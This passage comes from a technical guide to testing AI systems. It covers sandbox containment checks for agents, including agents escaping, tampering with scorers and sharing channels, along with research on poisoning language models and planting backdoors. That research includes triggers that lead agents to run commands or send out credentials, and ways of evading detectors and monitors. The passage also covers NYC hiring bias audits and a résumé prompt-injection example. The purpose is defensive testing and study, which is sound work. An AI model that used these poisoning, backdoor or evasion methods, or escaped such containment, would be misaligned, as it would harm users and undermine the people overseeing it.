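| **Open exit:** the agent can reach the internet | Run a harmless script in place of the agent and have it try to contact a server that the team owns outside | The server receives nothing, and monitoring reports every attempt |
| **Real target:** a name in the exercise belongs to someone | Look up every company name, web address and software package in the task | Each belongs to the team or is reserved for testing |
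| **Working key:** the agent finds a real password | Search the environment for passwords and keys, and try them | None works outside the exercise |
| **Shared channel:** agents contact each other | Give one agent a random code and search everything the others read and write | The code appears nowhere else |
| **Exposed scorer:** the agent reads or changes the scoring program | Keep the scorer on a separate machine and check its logs and files after each run | No access and no changes |
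| **Slow response:** nobody stops the run | Set off a false alarm on a Sunday night | A person has stopped all the agents within 15 minutes |
| **Uninformed victim:** an outsider learns too late | Rehearse a breach of an invented company | Staff can say what the agent did, and contact the company within 24 hours |

The second test takes little effort but is easy to forget. Someone writing a realistic exercise will probably invent a company with a plausible web address, and such addresses are often already taken. Internet standards reserve some names, such as those ending in ".test", so that nobody can own them.

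The script in the first test tries only the exits its author thought of, and a capable agent may find another. Skilled people should therefore attack the boundary before the agent runs, with more time than the agent will get. They should work from a list of the connections the exercise needs, with everything else blocked by default.

The number of agents also affects the risk. Suppose a team runs a single agent 1,000 times without an escape. By the rule of three, the escape rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a run with 1,200 agents would have a 97% chance of at least one escape, even if the agents never communicated. The single-agent runs also wouldn't test what 700 cooperating agents could do, so the team should increase the number of agents in steps and check the boundary again at each step.

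A completely isolated agent can't install software or look up documentation, so it may fail a task that it could complete in the real world, and its developer may then underestimate the danger. Local copies of the most useful packages and websites solve part of this problem. If the copies are poor, the developer should report that the agent's score is probably too low. It would be a mistake to open an internet connection in the hope that the agent will use it only for documentation.

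### Keeping the shop's own tests in scope

Several of the kitchen shop's planned tests could harm someone if the team ran them carelessly, even though the shop doesn't test cyber weapons. The architecture diagram can also help the team prevent this. For every arrow that leaves the copy of the system, the team needs to decide whether to cut the connection, replace the other end with a dummy, or leave it live with the owner's written permission.

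| Planned test | Who could be harmed | Safe arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a ticket | Customers who receive the planted web address | Use a copy of the system and an address that the shop owns |
| Overload | The model supplier and its other customers | Get the supplier's agreement, or use a dummy model that responds just as slowly |
| Refund to the wrong customer | People whose orders the tester uses | Use invented orders and the payment service's test mode |
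| Planted refund | The shop, if the attack succeeds | Use test mode, and check that its rules match the live ones |
| Second-language questions | Customers whose chats the team reads for comparison | Remove personal details first |
| Blind trust | Volunteers who believe a wrong answer about an appliance | Correct every wrong answer before they leave |

The overload test is the most likely to cause accidental trouble. If the shop's limits fail, 50 times its normal traffic will reach the supplier, which may mistake it for an attack and close the shop's account. The team can still measure its rate limit and spending cap with a dummy model.

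A dummy can also invalidate a test. If the payment service's test mode skips the check on who owns an order, the team cannot tell from 50 test calls, accepted or rejected, whether the live service enforces that check. The team should compare the test and live configurations, then make one live attempt using two orders that staff placed for this purpose and agreed to put at risk.

A one-page scope document, written before the run, should list which systems and accounts the test may touch, when it starts and ends, who can stop it, and whom to call if it reaches something else. The owner of each system, including outside suppliers, should sign it. When an agent carries out the test, network rules and permissions must also enforce the limits, because the agent may not follow a prompt instruction to stay within scope.

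The last row of the table needs no network rules. One of the deliberately wrong answers might say that a damaged kettle is safe to use, and some volunteers may own that kettle. So the researcher has to go through the wrong answers with each volunteer at the end, and should telephone anyone who left early.

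## Data tests: poisoning a language model with 250 documents

Someone who can't break into a company's servers may still change its model by writing text that the company later trains on. Security researchers call this data poisoning. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes. Many checks on training data rely on percentages or small samples, and both can miss 250 documents.

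### The experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size.

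The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that in this case would make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team chose gibberish partly because it can be measured during basic training, whereas many behaviours that do more harm show up reliably only after further training.

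To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives each of *n* tokens a probability *p* based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln *p*) ÷ *n*)

A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as unpredictable as a series of random choices among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful when perplexity increased by more than 50.

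The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

The team tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, so the true minimum lies between 100 and 250 and may vary with model size. Charts published by Anthropic suggest that larger models need fewer, which helps the attacker. The two largest models started to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250.

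Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. In fine-tuning, the team taught a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, though further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models. Anthropic thinks an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training set, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add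 more poisoned text by making that page longer.

### Results from 2026

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading commercial model steal data. Three other papers from 2026 give some idea of how the number varies.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data and then used clean data to train the models as agents. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned agents to send out a user's credentials without mentioning it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour.

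| Study | Behaviour | Poisoned documents or examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command | 2,500 | Worked on 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command | About 500,000 | Worked on 20.0% of prompts |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Sending out credentials | Fewer than 750 | Never reached 90% success |
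| Pallakonda and colleagues | Sending out credentials | About 1,000 or more | Often reached 90% success |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Response to a trigger | 23 | Worked more than 90% of the time |

The two results from Hu and colleagues each come from a single training run. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 tries. The trigger was a rare string of characters. With a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, poisoning 0.1% of the training data was enough for a success rate of 92.7% in the largest model.

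The figure of 250 is not a safety limit, because 23 examples were enough in one setting. A team that finds 200 suspicious documents therefore can't conclude that its model is safe.

The share of poisoned data still affects how often a backdoor activates without its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately over 161 training runs. Without the trigger, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed almost no backdoor behavior when the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker who uses too much poisoned data may therefore expose the backdoor.

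### Percentages and random audits

Suppose a team accepts a training set if no more than 0.1% of its documents look suspicious, and has people read a random sample of 10,000. The table shows what happens if an attacker has planted 250 documents.

| | One million documents | One billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of poisoned documents | 0.025% | 0.000025% |
| Suspicious documents that the limit allows | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
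| Chance that the sample contains a poisoned document | 92% | 0.25% |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance | About 12,000 | About 12 million |

The calculation is the same as for repeated attacks. A sample of 10,000 documents is 1% of the smaller set, so the chance that it includes at least one of the 250 poisoned documents is about 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or 92%. If readers recognise only one in five of the poisoned documents they see, the chance that they find any falls to 39%.

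Random audits work better on the small datasets that companies use for fine-tuning. If the kitchen shop fine-tuned a model on its 200,000 tickets and 250 of them were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include at least one poisoned ticket. If only 23 were poisoned, the chance would be 69%.

### Four ways to look for poison

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
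| Provenance check | Data from an unapproved source, or changed since approval | Poison that was already in an approved source |
| Control on who can write | An outsider or a single account adding too much | Many accounts working together; a dishonest employee |
| Search for anomalies | Gibberish, repeated phrases, sudden bursts of similar text | Ordinary-looking text that states something false |
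| Behavioural test after training | A backdoor whose trigger the tester finds | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tries |

Provenance means where data came from and what has happened to it since. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held or changed the data. A tester can pick 100 documents from the training set and trace each to an approved source. The tester can then alter a file in a test copy and check that the training program rejects it. But a complete record doesn't rule out poisoning at the source, where strangers may be able to add or change documents.

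Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a web page would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training set. Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comments. An attacker who chose only pages with comments would need to try about 6,300, so the security of the data depends heavily on how well websites control posting. But the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents in Souly's experiment, so 250 of them might not have the same effect.

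The kitchen shop could limit its fine-tuning set to five tickets per customer account. An attacker would then need 50 accounts to plant 250 tickets. To test the limit, a tester can submit 20 marked tickets from one account and count how many reach the training set.

Searches for anomalies would probably have caught Souly's documents, since half a page of random tokens looks strange. Hu and colleagues instead wrote documents that stated the harmful rule in ordinary technical prose, which is harder to filter. In the largest model, these documents had a success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for imitation conversations.

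If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion clean documents, reviewers get a million false alarms and at most 250 real finds. A filter that removes 60% of the poison would reduce 250 documents to 100, too few for Souly's gibberish attack, but an attacker who knew the removal rate could plant 625 so that 250 remained.

Behavioural tests have to work without knowing the trigger. Poisoned models in Hu's experiment scored almost the same as clean ones on general benchmarks (58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size). For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and searched for the triggers without using the training data. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 candidates and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. This overstates how well the method would find an unknown trigger,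 because the researchers had put the real one on the list of candidates. In one model, 97% of random candidates also produced the behaviour, so ranking first meant very little.

Another approach is to read the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method failed in both cases where the attacker had trained the model to evade it.

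A team can also monitor for harmful behavior instead of looking for the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before the agent runs it. It caught every malicious call in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the malicious calls contained the same command, so the result is little evidence of how well the monitor would catch other attacks. It also can't catch a backdoor that only gives false advice, because that involves no tool call.

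The kitchen shop could find out which of its own checks work by poisoning a throwaway model:

1. In a copy of the system, submit 1,000 tickets that teach the model to answer in German whenever a message contains an invented phrase.
2. Run the normal data checks and record how many tickets each one stops.
3. Fine-tune one model on whatever remains, one on all 1,000 tickets, and one on clean data only.
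4. Try the phrase on all three.
5. Give the second and third models to a tester who knows neither the phrase nor which model is poisoned.
6. Delete the models and the planted tickets.

The data checks pass if the phrase has no effect on the first model but works on the second. If it does not work on the second, the poison was too weak and the result is "not tested". Step 5 shows whether the shop could still find a simple backdoor if the data checks failed. One correct answer from the tester could be luck, so the shop should repeat this step with several pairs.

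### Poison in a retrieval store

A single poisoned document in a retrieval store can affect answers as soon as the system indexes it. Poisoning training data usually takes many documents, and the attacker has to wait for the next model, but the effect can then appear in any conversation that contains the trigger.

Poison in a retrieval store is easier to trace than poison in training data. The team can check the logs for the passage the assistant retrieved before a bad answer, but no log connects an answer to one of a billion training documents. To remove poison from a retrieval store, the team deletes the document and rebuilds the index. Deleting a training document leaves the weights unchanged, so the team must retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

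The kitchen shop's ticket store could supply both the index and the fine-tuning data. If the shop fine-tuned on tickets, a planted ticket could enter the index that night and be used to train the model months later. A security engineer who found the ticket in the index would also have to check every fine-tuning set created since the customer submitted it.

### The pillar's own tests

None of the five tests in OWASP's data pillar has poisoning in its title, so a data team also needs MOD-03 and INF-05 from the other pillars. One of the five, DAT-02, deals with runtime exfiltration, which the marked-secret test for EchoLeak covers. The other four deal with what a training set contains and whether the organisation should have it.

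**Training data exposure (DAT-01)** concerns leaks of the training data, either from storage or through the model. To test for leaks through the model, a tester can put random codes into a fine-tuning set, some once, some ten times and some 100 times, and then try to make the model complete them. If it reproduces only the codes that appeared 100 times, removing duplicates would probably help. To test storage, the tester should also try to open the training files from an account that shouldn't have access to them.

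**Dataset diversity and coverage (DAT-03)** concerns who and what is missing from a dataset. Percentages can mislead here too. If 1% of a 2,000-question test set comes from second-language customers, the set has only 20 questions from them. An assistant that answers 18 of these correctly has a measured accuracy of 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The team should therefore set a minimum number of examples for each group.

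**Harmful content in data (DAT-04)** includes abuse, illegal material and dangerous advice, such as an old staff reply that tells a customer to tape up a damaged cable. Such content is often common enough for random audits to find it. If 1% of documents contain abuse, a random sample of 10,000 will include about 100 of them. The tester should also read a sample of what the filter removed, because a filter that deletes angry complaints may remove many of the tickets about dangerous products.

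**Data minimisation and consent (DAT-05)** checks whether the organisation needs each piece of personal data and is allowed to use it for training. Some US state privacy laws limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes the business has disclosed, according to CIPL (2025), a policy think tank. A tester can choose 100 records and look for a stated purpose and permission for each. The tester can also train the model without a field, such as the customer's postcode. If the results are just as good, the shop will find it hard to argue that it needs the field.

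### One inventory for three purposes

Security, privacy and fairness teams need many of the same facts about a dataset. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) already lists access controls, validation, minimisation and anonymisation together for the stage at which an organisation collects data. The kitchen shop could keep one inventory with an entry like this for each source:

| Field | Entry for the ticket store | Security | Privacy | Fairness |
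|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Customers, through a public form; support staff | Who could plant poison | Whose data the shop holds | Who is missing, such as customers who only phone |
| Purpose | Customer support; fine-tuning for those who agreed | Whether a copy has an approved use | Whether the shop may train on it | Whether some groups agree less often |
| Content | Totals by month, subject and language | Sudden changes that need an explanation | Whether the shop collects more than it needs | Gaps in coverage |
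| Version | Date and digital fingerprint of each export | Whether someone changed the file | Which versions contain a deleted customer | Which data a test result refers to |
| Copies | Index, fine-tuning set, test set | Where to remove poison | Where to delete personal data | Whether test questions leaked into training |

A security engineer may need to know which tickets came from the same account, while a privacy officer may want the shop to delete the records of who wrote them. The shop could replace each account name with a random number, store the key that links numbers to accounts separately, and delete the key after a fixed period. That period has to be long enough to investigate a model trained on the tickets.

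Fairness creates a similar problem, because the shop can't check how well it serves second-language customers without knowing which customers they are. OWASP's *AI Privacy* counts fairness among the individual's rights under privacy law, along with consent and erasure, so leaving out this information is not automatically safer. CIPL argues for applying data minimisation flexibly and balancing risks against benefits. A few hundred volunteers who state their first language would probably be enough, so the shop would not have to label every customer.

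An inventory can be wrong, so it needs testing too. Someone should pick ten records from the fine-tuning set and trace them to their source, then pick ten tickets at the source and find every copy. If a copy turns up in a spreadsheet that isn't in the inventory, the shop can't be sure it can remove every copy of a poisoned ticket or delete all of a customer's data when she asks.

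## Responsible-AI tests: bias audits of hiring software in New York City

The kitchen shop can choose whether to check how well its assistant serves second-language customers, but since July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly bias audit of software that helps employers decide whom to hire. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The study's results show how a responsible-AI test works when the law requires it but sets no pass mark.

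### What the law covers

The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify job applicants or candidates for promotion, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the second condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

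The law applies to screening at every stage of hiring, so it can cover a program that only sorts résumés before interviews. It does not cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied yet.

The law can cover a product at one company and not at another, because each employer decides how much weight to give the tool's output. In the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter asked about a score based 90% on a panel interview and 10% on a machine-learning tool. Under the final wording, such a tool would probably fall outside the law. Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

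An employer whose tool is covered must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors. The employer remains responsible even though, according to Wright and colleagues, most employers lease their tools from a vendor.

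The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit's date, the source of the data and the results for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's rule does not require employers to offer another selection process, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out".

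The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these requirements, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. It refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### Calculating an impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 180 women for interviews:

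- Men: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%, so the impact ratio is 1.
- Women: 36 ÷ 180 = 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67.

The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and then for combinations such as Asian women.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, compare such results with the four-fifths rule of US employment practice. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The example's ratio is 0.67, and the tool would have had to select 44 women, eight more than it did, to reach 0.8. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

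Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), a list of questions and answers, confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds. One example in the department's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

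Small groups make the ratios unreliable. In another of the department's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The highest group's rate, which serves as the baseline, may also be high partly by luck. Suppose a fair tool selects half of all applicants, and an auditor compares 14 groups of 50 people. By chance alone, the highest rate would typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, a ratio of roughly 0.6.

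The rule lets auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A minimum number of people would be a better limit. In the "culture fit" example, a group of four applicants has to stay in because it is 2.4% of the total, but in an audit of a million people, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000.

For tools that give scores, the auditor counts the people in each group who score above the median of all applicants. This can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but 18 of the 20 highest scores belong to men. The official impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio for interviews is 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11.

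The calculation is easy to get wrong, and the department's own résumé-screening example is inconsistent. In its table by race, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, an impact ratio of 0.97. In its table by race and sex, the Hispanic subgroups add up to 172 of 395, which would give 0.84. The totals for the other racial groups match. Every audit should include a check that the subgroups add up, which takes a few minutes.

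### What employers published

For the 2024 study, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Others may have sent their notices by e-mail or put the audit on a page that the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer should have published one.

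The same uncertainty affects the published results. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in that study's audits were above 0.8. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a good reason not to publish it, because doing so could lead to a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year and note that a lawsuit could cost much more. The 96% may therefore reflect which employers were willing to publish, and the share could be lower across all the tools in use.

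Gerchick and colleagues collected a larger set of 116 audits, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city has no central register. Some employers or auditors had put the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so comparing two years required a saved copy of the old one. The collection included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software meets the law's definition.

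Missing data weakened many of these audits. Applicants often do not state their sex or race, and auditors have to leave those applicants out of the ratios. In the department's résumé example, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If only 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule.

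Combining data from several employers can also hide a disparity at one of them. The rule allows an audit to use data from several employers with the same tool, provided an employer that has already used the tool contributes its own data. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them select 30 men and 30 women, and the tenth selects 30 men and 15 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5 at the tenth employer but 0.95 in the combined data, and the tenth employer can publish the combined figure.

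The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An audit may leave out certain periods if the summary discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe software that their auditing firm built to automate the calculation for this law, and they list data requirements and data reliability among the remaining difficulties.

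### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper, a law firm, and *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, give similar accounts. Both accounts come from firms that sell help with such laws, so they have a reason to stress the risk to employers.

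The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. Three-quarters of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Because complaints can fail to reach the department, the very small number it received is weak evidence that employers were complying.

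The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits, looking for breaches of the law's requirements, such as flawed data or an auditor who was not independent. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 possible ones, though a company could have had more than one. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review could not show how many others should have published one. According to DLA Piper, the department did not use its own workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

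The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department is allowed to do so and rarely does.

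### Changes in 2026

The 2021 law does not seem to have changed. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's undated web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* provides the law and its rule and mentions no amendment.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff, a research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. He attended a City Council hearing on AI in October, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) says his strategy emphasises existing laws. More investigators could find more missing audits, but they could not use Local Law 144 to penalise an employer for a low impact ratio.

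Since 1 January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has instead prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It also prohibits using zip codes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* lists newer laws on automated employment decisions in other states, including one in Connecticut that took effect in October 2026 and one in Colorado due to take effect in January 2027.

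The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) removed its AI guidance in 2025, but federal discrimination law still applies to decisions made with software, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out. A company that hires in several states may therefore need to measure both its impact ratios and their causes.

### The audit as a test case

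Suppose the kitchen shop opens an office in New York and leases a tool that screens applicants for support jobs. The threat, which requires no attacker, is that the tool rejects suitable people from some groups more often than from others. This threat concerns the model, its training data and the cut-off score. The closest tests in OWASP's catalogue are APP-10, on content bias, and DAT-03, on gaps in a dataset.

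Procedure:

1. Record the tool's version, the cut-off score and the period to examine before anyone sees results by group.
2. Count all applicants and selections at the cut-off score that the shop actually uses. Calculate the impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together.
3. Work out how many of the rejected applicants of unknown sex or race would have to belong to a group to bring its ratio below 0.8.
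4. Have two recruiters grade every application without seeing the applicant's name or the tool's result. Compare how many suitable people the tool rejected in each group.
5. Copy 200 applications, change only details that suggest sex or race, such as the first name, and count how often the tool's decision changes.

Expected result: the tool selects suitable applicants at similar rates in every group, and the changed details make no difference.

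The test passes if every group of at least 100 applicants has an impact ratio of 0.8 or more and the decision changes in at most two of the 200 pairs. Smaller groups count as "not tested". If missing data could plausibly bring a ratio below 0.8, the result is "inconclusive". The head of personnel sets these limits after taking legal advice, and the shop repeats the test after any change to the tool, the cut-off score or the kind of job.

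The first step prevents someone from trying several periods and reporting only the most flattering one. Repeating the test after a change goes further than the city's rule, which sets a yearly deadline but does not mention model updates. A vendor that released a new version every month could replace the audited version 12 times before the next audit.

The fourth step helps explain a failure. One commenter on the city's draft objected that an impact ratio treats any difference between groups as bias. In the earlier example, the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 180 women, so the impact ratio is 0.67 whether or not the recruiters agree with its selections. If they consider exactly those 96 people suitable, the tool has matched their judgement, and the shop should look for the cause in the job advertisement, its requirements or the recruiters' own standards. If they consider 60 women suitable,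 including the 36, the tool has rejected 24 women whom the shop might have wanted to hire.

### How this differs from a security test

Evidence of bias in a hiring tool comes from the whole population of applicants, and a tester cannot reproduce it with a single input. One rejected woman proves very little, because the same tool rejected 140 men, whereas a security tester who obtains one refund for somebody else's order has proved that the payment service has a flaw. In the example, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 40 audits of a fair tool, so even a clear failure leaves some doubt.

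The limit is also a value judgement, because it affects how a fixed number of interviews is divided between people. With wrongful refunds, people may disagree about how much a company should spend on prevention, but hardly anyone thinks a higher rate would be fairer. The shop could also pass without helping any women. If the tool selected 50 men instead of 60, the men's selection rate would fall to 25% and the women's ratio would rise to 0.8. A report should therefore include the selection rates as well as the ratio.

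Security testers can usually create the data they need, such as a random code in a document, but bias auditors mostly depend on real applicants who are willing to state their sex and race. The city does not let auditors infer this information from names or other details. This rule avoids false guesses about individuals, but it leaves gaps in the data that only applicants can fill.

The order of events also differs. The rule requires historical data where an employer has enough of it, so the tool has already rejected people by the time an auditor calculates the ratio. An employer that has no such data yet may use other employers' data or test data. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak before it disclosed the flaw, while an employer in New York must publish its audit results before it uses the tool and does not have to repair anything.

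### Whether to join the two kinds of testing

OWASP's AI Testing Guide argues that security is not sufficient and that the real objective is trustworthiness. OWASP's AI Exchange focuses on security, though its material on privacy also touches on fairness.

One argument for combining security tests with responsible-AI tests is that an applicant loses the same job whether an attacker altered the hiring tool or its training data were unbalanced. The two kinds of test can also share records, such as the organization's data inventory.

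Some problems concern both security testers and bias auditors. For example, applicants might hide an instruction in white text in their résumés that tells a language model to give them the top score. A security tester would call this indirect prompt injection. If men use the trick more often than women, it also lowers the women's impact ratio, and a bias auditor who did not know about the trick might blame the training data.

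The argument for a narrower focus is that security testers have different expertise. They have to keep up with attackers who change their methods every month, and they already have public catalogues, severity scores and procedures for reporting flaws. Few of them know employment law or have the authority to decide how large a gap in hiring is acceptable. If they also ran bias tests, they might apply the formula correctly but not notice that half the applicants were missing from the data.

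| | One joint plan | Separate plans |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | The team needs people who understand attacks, statistics and employment law | Each team knows its own subject but may miss a cause that lies in the other's |
| Ownership | One person sees all the findings but may have no authority over hiring | Most findings have an obvious owner, but some fall between the teams |
| Severity | A single scale makes very different harms look comparable | Each scale has a clear meaning, but somebody still has to divide the budget |

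New York's experience shows the problems with splitting oversight among separate offices. One agency checks whether an audit exists, a second handles discrimination complaints, and a third, the federal EEOC, applies the four-fifths rule. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and satisfy the first agency, and no one is required to tell the other two. The city also had technical experts in another office, but the Comptroller found that the first agency had not consulted them. A company with separate security and fairness teams could easily fail to share results or consult its own experts in the same way.

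A joint plan would not have solved the severity problem. On the kitchen shop's scale, unequal screening might have a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2, for a score of 6, the same as the hidden instruction in a support ticket. An engineer could remove the ticket the same afternoon, but the shop might need months to collect better data and agree on new hiring criteria. If managers judge the team by how many issues with a score of 6 it closes, the hiring problem will probably stay open.

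The shop needs only one threat model, one data inventory and one record of findings for both kinds of testing, and can keep the rest separate. Each finding should have a named owner with the authority to act on it. The security engineer can rate attacks by the damage they could do, while the head of personnel rates bias by how many applicants it affects and what they lose. Because responsible-AI tests are slow and easy to cut, the shop should reserve a fixed part of the testing budget for them.

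## Other ways to organise the tests: by risk, by requirement and by impact

Teams with the same threat model can still group their tests in different ways, and what they overlook depends partly on the grouping they choose. OWASP's guide groups tests into four pillars, roughly by the part of the system they concern. Singapore's government has published a scheme that starts from five risks, another OWASP project starts from the controls a secure system should have, and Microsoft's red team starts from the harm a failure could cause.

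### By risk: Singapore's Starter Kit

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) as voluntary guidelines for testing a finished application before release. IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications, and on comments from more than 60. The first version covers applications that produce text, and IMDA plans to add agents and other media.

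| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Parts to examine if it fails | Core benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
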